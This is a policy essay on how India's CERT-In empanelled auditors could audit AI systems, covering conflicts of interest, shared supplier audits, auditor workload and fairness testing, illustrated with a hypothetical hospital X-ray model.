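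Whether an organisation's own staff can audit its AI system impartially depends largely on whom they report to. An internal auditor who reports to a hospital's board, for example, can criticise the team that runs the hospital's X-ray model. An engineer on that team would be auditing their own work, and a colleague whose bonus depends on the model's launch would have a similar conflict of interest.

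An outside firm can have the same problem if it helped build the system. Suppose a security firm installed the filter that blocks hostile inputs to the hospital's model. If the firm later audits the filter, it has a reason to test only the attacks it prepared for. The 2025 policy calls such overlaps "inherent conflicts" and requires the parties to disclose and manage them, but doesn't ban them. The firm could send a different team, but hiring another firm is safer because both teams would still work for the company that sold the filter.

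Advice is harder to classify. A firm that gave the hospital's staff a one-day course on prompt injection can probably still audit the model. If the firm wrote the hospital's AI policy, chose the model and set the threshold for marking an X-ray urgent, it would be auditing its own decisions. CERT-In's definition does not mention advice, although "organizational interests" could cover it. The stock exchange's two-year ban on auditors who have done consulting work for a broker is much clearer.

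Ranking the system also creates a conflict, because a higher tier means a deeper audit, which costs more. The hospital may want a low tier, while an auditor who expects to win the contract may want a high one. One solution is to pay someone else a small fixed fee to check the tier before the hospital invites bids.

Reading 5,000 answers from a chat assistant takes a long time, so an auditor may use another language model to mark them. If both models come from the same supplier, they may share weaknesses, and the marking model may pass the answers that the assistant gets wrong. The auditor should check a sample by hand and name the marking model in the report.

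### When the supplier tests its own model

The supplier that built the X-ray model knows its weak points and has access to the training data, which the hospital's auditor may never see. The supplier's test results are useful evidence, but they are not an independent assessment, because the supplier chose and ran the tests and loses sales if the model fails.

The supplier could instead pay an outside firm to audit the model once and share the report with every customer. As an invented example, suppose 50 hospitals use the same model and each hospital's full audit takes 60 person-days, 40 for the model and 20 for how the hospital has set it up.

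- Separate audits: 50 × 60 = 3,000 person-days
- One shared audit of the model: 40 + (50 × 20) = 1,040 person-days

The shared audit saves about two-thirds of the work and spares the supplier from opening its training records to 50 auditors. But a single lenient auditor could mislead all 50 hospitals. Each hospital should therefore read the scope, check that the report covers the version it uses, and have its own auditor repeat a few of the tests on local X-rays. Patients, equipment and staff differ between hospitals, so a model that worked well in the shared audit may still do badly in one of them.

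It is not confirmed whether CERT-In accepts shared audits.

### When the auditee pays

Almost every audit by a panel firm has this conflict, because the client chooses and pays the auditor. As Mondaq explains, the 2025 policy requires commercial terms that protect the auditor's objectivity, but the auditor will still want the client to hire it again next year.

Leniency is harder to detect in AI audits than in conventional ones. If a conventional auditor misses a published flaw in a server, a second firm can scan the server and prove it. Someone auditing a chat assistant has more discretion. They could try 50 simple attacks or 5,000 difficult ones, and might truthfully report either way that none succeeded.

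The contract can reduce this discretion if it fixes the kinds of test, the sample sizes and the measures of fairness before the work begins. The auditor should be free to add tests but should have to explain any it drops. According to AZB & Partners, clients may also include liability clauses that cover the auditor and its staff. Such a clause would be more useful when the auditor skipped an agreed test than when it ran the test properly and the model failed later, because the same attack can fail against a language model one day and succeed the next.

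### Does a firm need separate approval for AI?

The 2025 policy lists AI system audits among the work it covers and requires no extra approval for them, so a firm already on the panel can presumably accept an AI audit under its existing approval. It is unconfirmed whether the November guidelines add a separate AI approval or change the entry test.

Clients then have to judge a firm's AI skills for themselves. According to another Mondaq article, they must check each auditor against CERT-In's public "Snapshot Information". This information can confirm that a person works for the firm, but may not show whether that person can test a model for bias.

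A better check would be to ask the firm how it would audit the hospital's model. A competent team should ask early who confirmed the diagnoses in the test data, because labels taken from the model's own past results would make the test circular. A team that talks only about servers and passwords probably lacks the skills for the rest of the audit.

### Joining the AI audit to the yearly security audit

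There is no confirmed rule on whether an organisation may combine its AI audit with its yearly audit. The 2025 policy seems to allow it, since the yearly audit should cover all of an organisation's information and communication technology. The policy also lets organisations arrange additional audits during the year, so a separate AI audit would be acceptable.

Combining the AI audit with the yearly audit avoids duplicate work. The X-ray model runs on servers, uses staff accounts and produces logs, all of which the yearly audit should examine anyway. A single team would also find it easier to trace an attack from a hostile file, through the model, to the patient database.

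The timing may not suit both, however. If the yearly audit takes place in March and the supplier replaces the model in May, the hospital should not wait ten months to test the new version. The AI work may also be reduced to a few pages at the back of a long report. The hospital could have the auditor examine the shared infrastructure once a year and test the model on a separate schedule, with its own budget and report.

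If different firms do the two parts, the hospital needs to decide which firm tests anything that falls under both, such as the model's access to patient files. Otherwise, each firm may assume the other is covering that access, and neither would check whether the model can open files it doesn't need.

### How the results reach CERT-In

If an empanelled firm carries out the AI audit, the 2025 policy's reporting rules presumably apply. The firm would have to send CERT-In information within five days of the end of the audit and warn it immediately of any breach or high-risk vulnerability.

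This works well for a security flaw, such as a model account that can read every patient's file. It is less clear what the auditor should do if they find that the model often misses a disease in women. That finding could be more urgent for patients than the account, but it may not count as a "vulnerability". The hospital should act on it immediately whether or not the auditor has to tell CERT-In.

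These arrangements do not cover audits by the hospital's own staff or by an outside firm that is not on the panel. No separate route for the results of such audits is confirmed, although the duty to report incidents would still apply. If the guidelines allow these audits for lower-risk systems, CERT-In may learn very little about how those systems perform.

That would limit one of the benefits of auditing. According to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), the agency analyses audit findings for common weaknesses and uses them to issue guidance on secure design. It could do the same for AI, but only if firms report their tests in a comparable form. A report that an assistant resisted attacks is of little use to CERT-In unless it also gives the number and type of attacks.

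### How many auditors are available?

The panel had 231 organisations in January 2026, according to PIB. That is more than twice the 96 that Trusted Info Systems counted in July 2021. No later figure is confirmed.

Most of the audits in 2025 were in banking and finance, power and energy, and transport. A bank may therefore find many firms that know its business, while a hospital may find few that have worked with medical systems. PIB did not give the number of audits, so its figures do not show how busy the firms are. The National Stock Exchange of India advises brokers to check how many exchange members an auditor is serving and how large the auditor's team is, which suggests that overstretched auditors are a practical concern.

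The number of panel firms that have shown they can test AI systems is not confirmed. The closest thing to a public measure is the CSPAI certificate in AI security, which *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* mentions. The number of people who hold it is not confirmed. Its syllabus is also unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether the certificate covers fairness or model risk. Individuals hold the certificate, so a firm could lose its only holder after winning a contract.

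CERT-In trained 20,799 officers and professionals in 2025, according to PIB, but that total covers cybersecurity training in general and is not a count of AI auditors.

The table below gives a rough estimate of the workload, in which only the number of panel firms is a real figure. It assumes that each system needs one outside audit a year, an audit takes 60 person-days, and an auditor works 220 days a year. One column spreads the work across the whole panel, and another assumes that only a quarter of the firms, or 58, can do it.

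| AI systems audited each year | Audits per firm (231 firms) | Audits per firm (58 firms) | Full-time auditors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9 | 34 | 545 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 172 | 2,727 |
| 50,000 | 216 | 862 | 13,636 |

The middle row would apply if 5,000 organisations each had two systems that needed an outside audit, which does not seem high for India. With 58 capable firms, each firm would need about 47 people working on AI audits all year, but the 2020 procedure let a firm join the panel with five technical staff.

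A firm with ten AI testers and 172 audits could spend only about 13 person-days on each, instead of 60. It would have to turn clients away, raise its prices or do less testing. Doing less testing is the worst option because the client may not notice.

Demand for outside auditors depends heavily on the eligibility rule. If organisations can audit their own low- and moderate-risk systems, demand could be close to the figure in the top row. If every AI system needs an empanelled firm, even the figure in the bottom row could be too low. If shared audits saved as much work for every system in the middle row as they did for the 50 hospitals, the number of full-time auditors needed would fall from 2,727 to about 945. Many systems are custom-built, though, so the real saving would be smaller.

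### Can a network tester judge fairness?

The most serious objection to relying on the panel is that a firm can pass its entry test without showing that it can tell whether a model treats people fairly or whether a hospital has validated the model properly.

A hypothetical test of the X-ray model illustrates the gap. It uses scans from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 people in each group have a certain disease.

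| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients the model missed | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy patients it wrongly flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Total errors | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The model misses three times as many ill women as ill men, but an auditor who compared only its accuracy would report that it works equally well for both groups. The auditor can find this difference without advanced mathematics, but needs to know that a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of error for each, and that missing a disease is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan.

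In *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems*, Nair (2026), who runs the company Cybernetic, similarly argues that cybersecurity professionals in general need to understand enough about data and statistics to help explain how AI models learn and make predictions. That standard is reasonable for security testers, who should recognise when the audit needs a statistician but don't have to become one.

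The objection doesn't justify replacing the panel with AI specialists, who often lack its traditional security skills. A data scientist might measure the X-ray model's errors accurately but never check whether its account can delete patient records. For an AI agent with access to money or private files, those skills may prevent more harm than any test of the model.

### Mixed teams, training or a specialist list

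A mixed team is the quickest solution. For the hospital, it might include two security testers, a statistician and a radiologist who can judge whether a missed diagnosis matters. The 2025 policy bans outside consultants, so a panel firm would have to hire the specialists permanently, and a small firm may not have enough work for them.

The hospital could solve this by hiring the statistician and the radiologist itself, since the policy lets auditees bring in specialists. The empanelled firm would sign the security findings and the specialists their own. The specialists would need to be as independent as the firm, so the radiologist should not be someone who persuaded the hospital to buy the model.

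Firms also need more than one person with each important skill. AZB & Partners note that the 2025 policy calls for a "maker-checker" arrangement, in which one person does the work and another checks it. If a firm has only one statistician, the checker may be unable to correct the analysis in the fairness section.

Training would increase the supply of auditors more slowly. Security testers already know how to look for ways around a rule, so they could probably learn to test for prompt injection within weeks. Learning to choose a fair comparison between groups of patients, or to notice that the test data is unrepresentative, takes longer. CSPAI could help with both kinds of skill if its syllabus covers them, but passing an exam would not be enough to show that someone can run a real audit.

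CERT-In could also create a specialist list within the panel. It might test applicants on a working AI system with planted faults, such as a poisoned training set, an agent with excessive permissions or a model that performs worse for one group. This would resemble the current entry test and give clients a better reason to trust a firm's AI work. CERT-In has not confirmed any plan for such a list.

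The fairness part would be hard to mark because experts can disagree about which gaps are acceptable. CERT-In could avoid much of the disagreement by marking whether the firm measured the gap correctly and explained its limits. A specialist list would also make the shortage worse at first. If only 20 firms passed, each would face 500 audits a year, based on the middle row of the estimate.

Other governments face similar problems. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) examines the challenges facing the third-party AI assurance market and possible ways to support its quality. India has an advantage because it already has a vetted panel, a practical entry test and a way to suspend poor auditors. It could require mixed teams for high-risk and critical systems now, and make the specialist list compulsory only once enough firms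 have passed.
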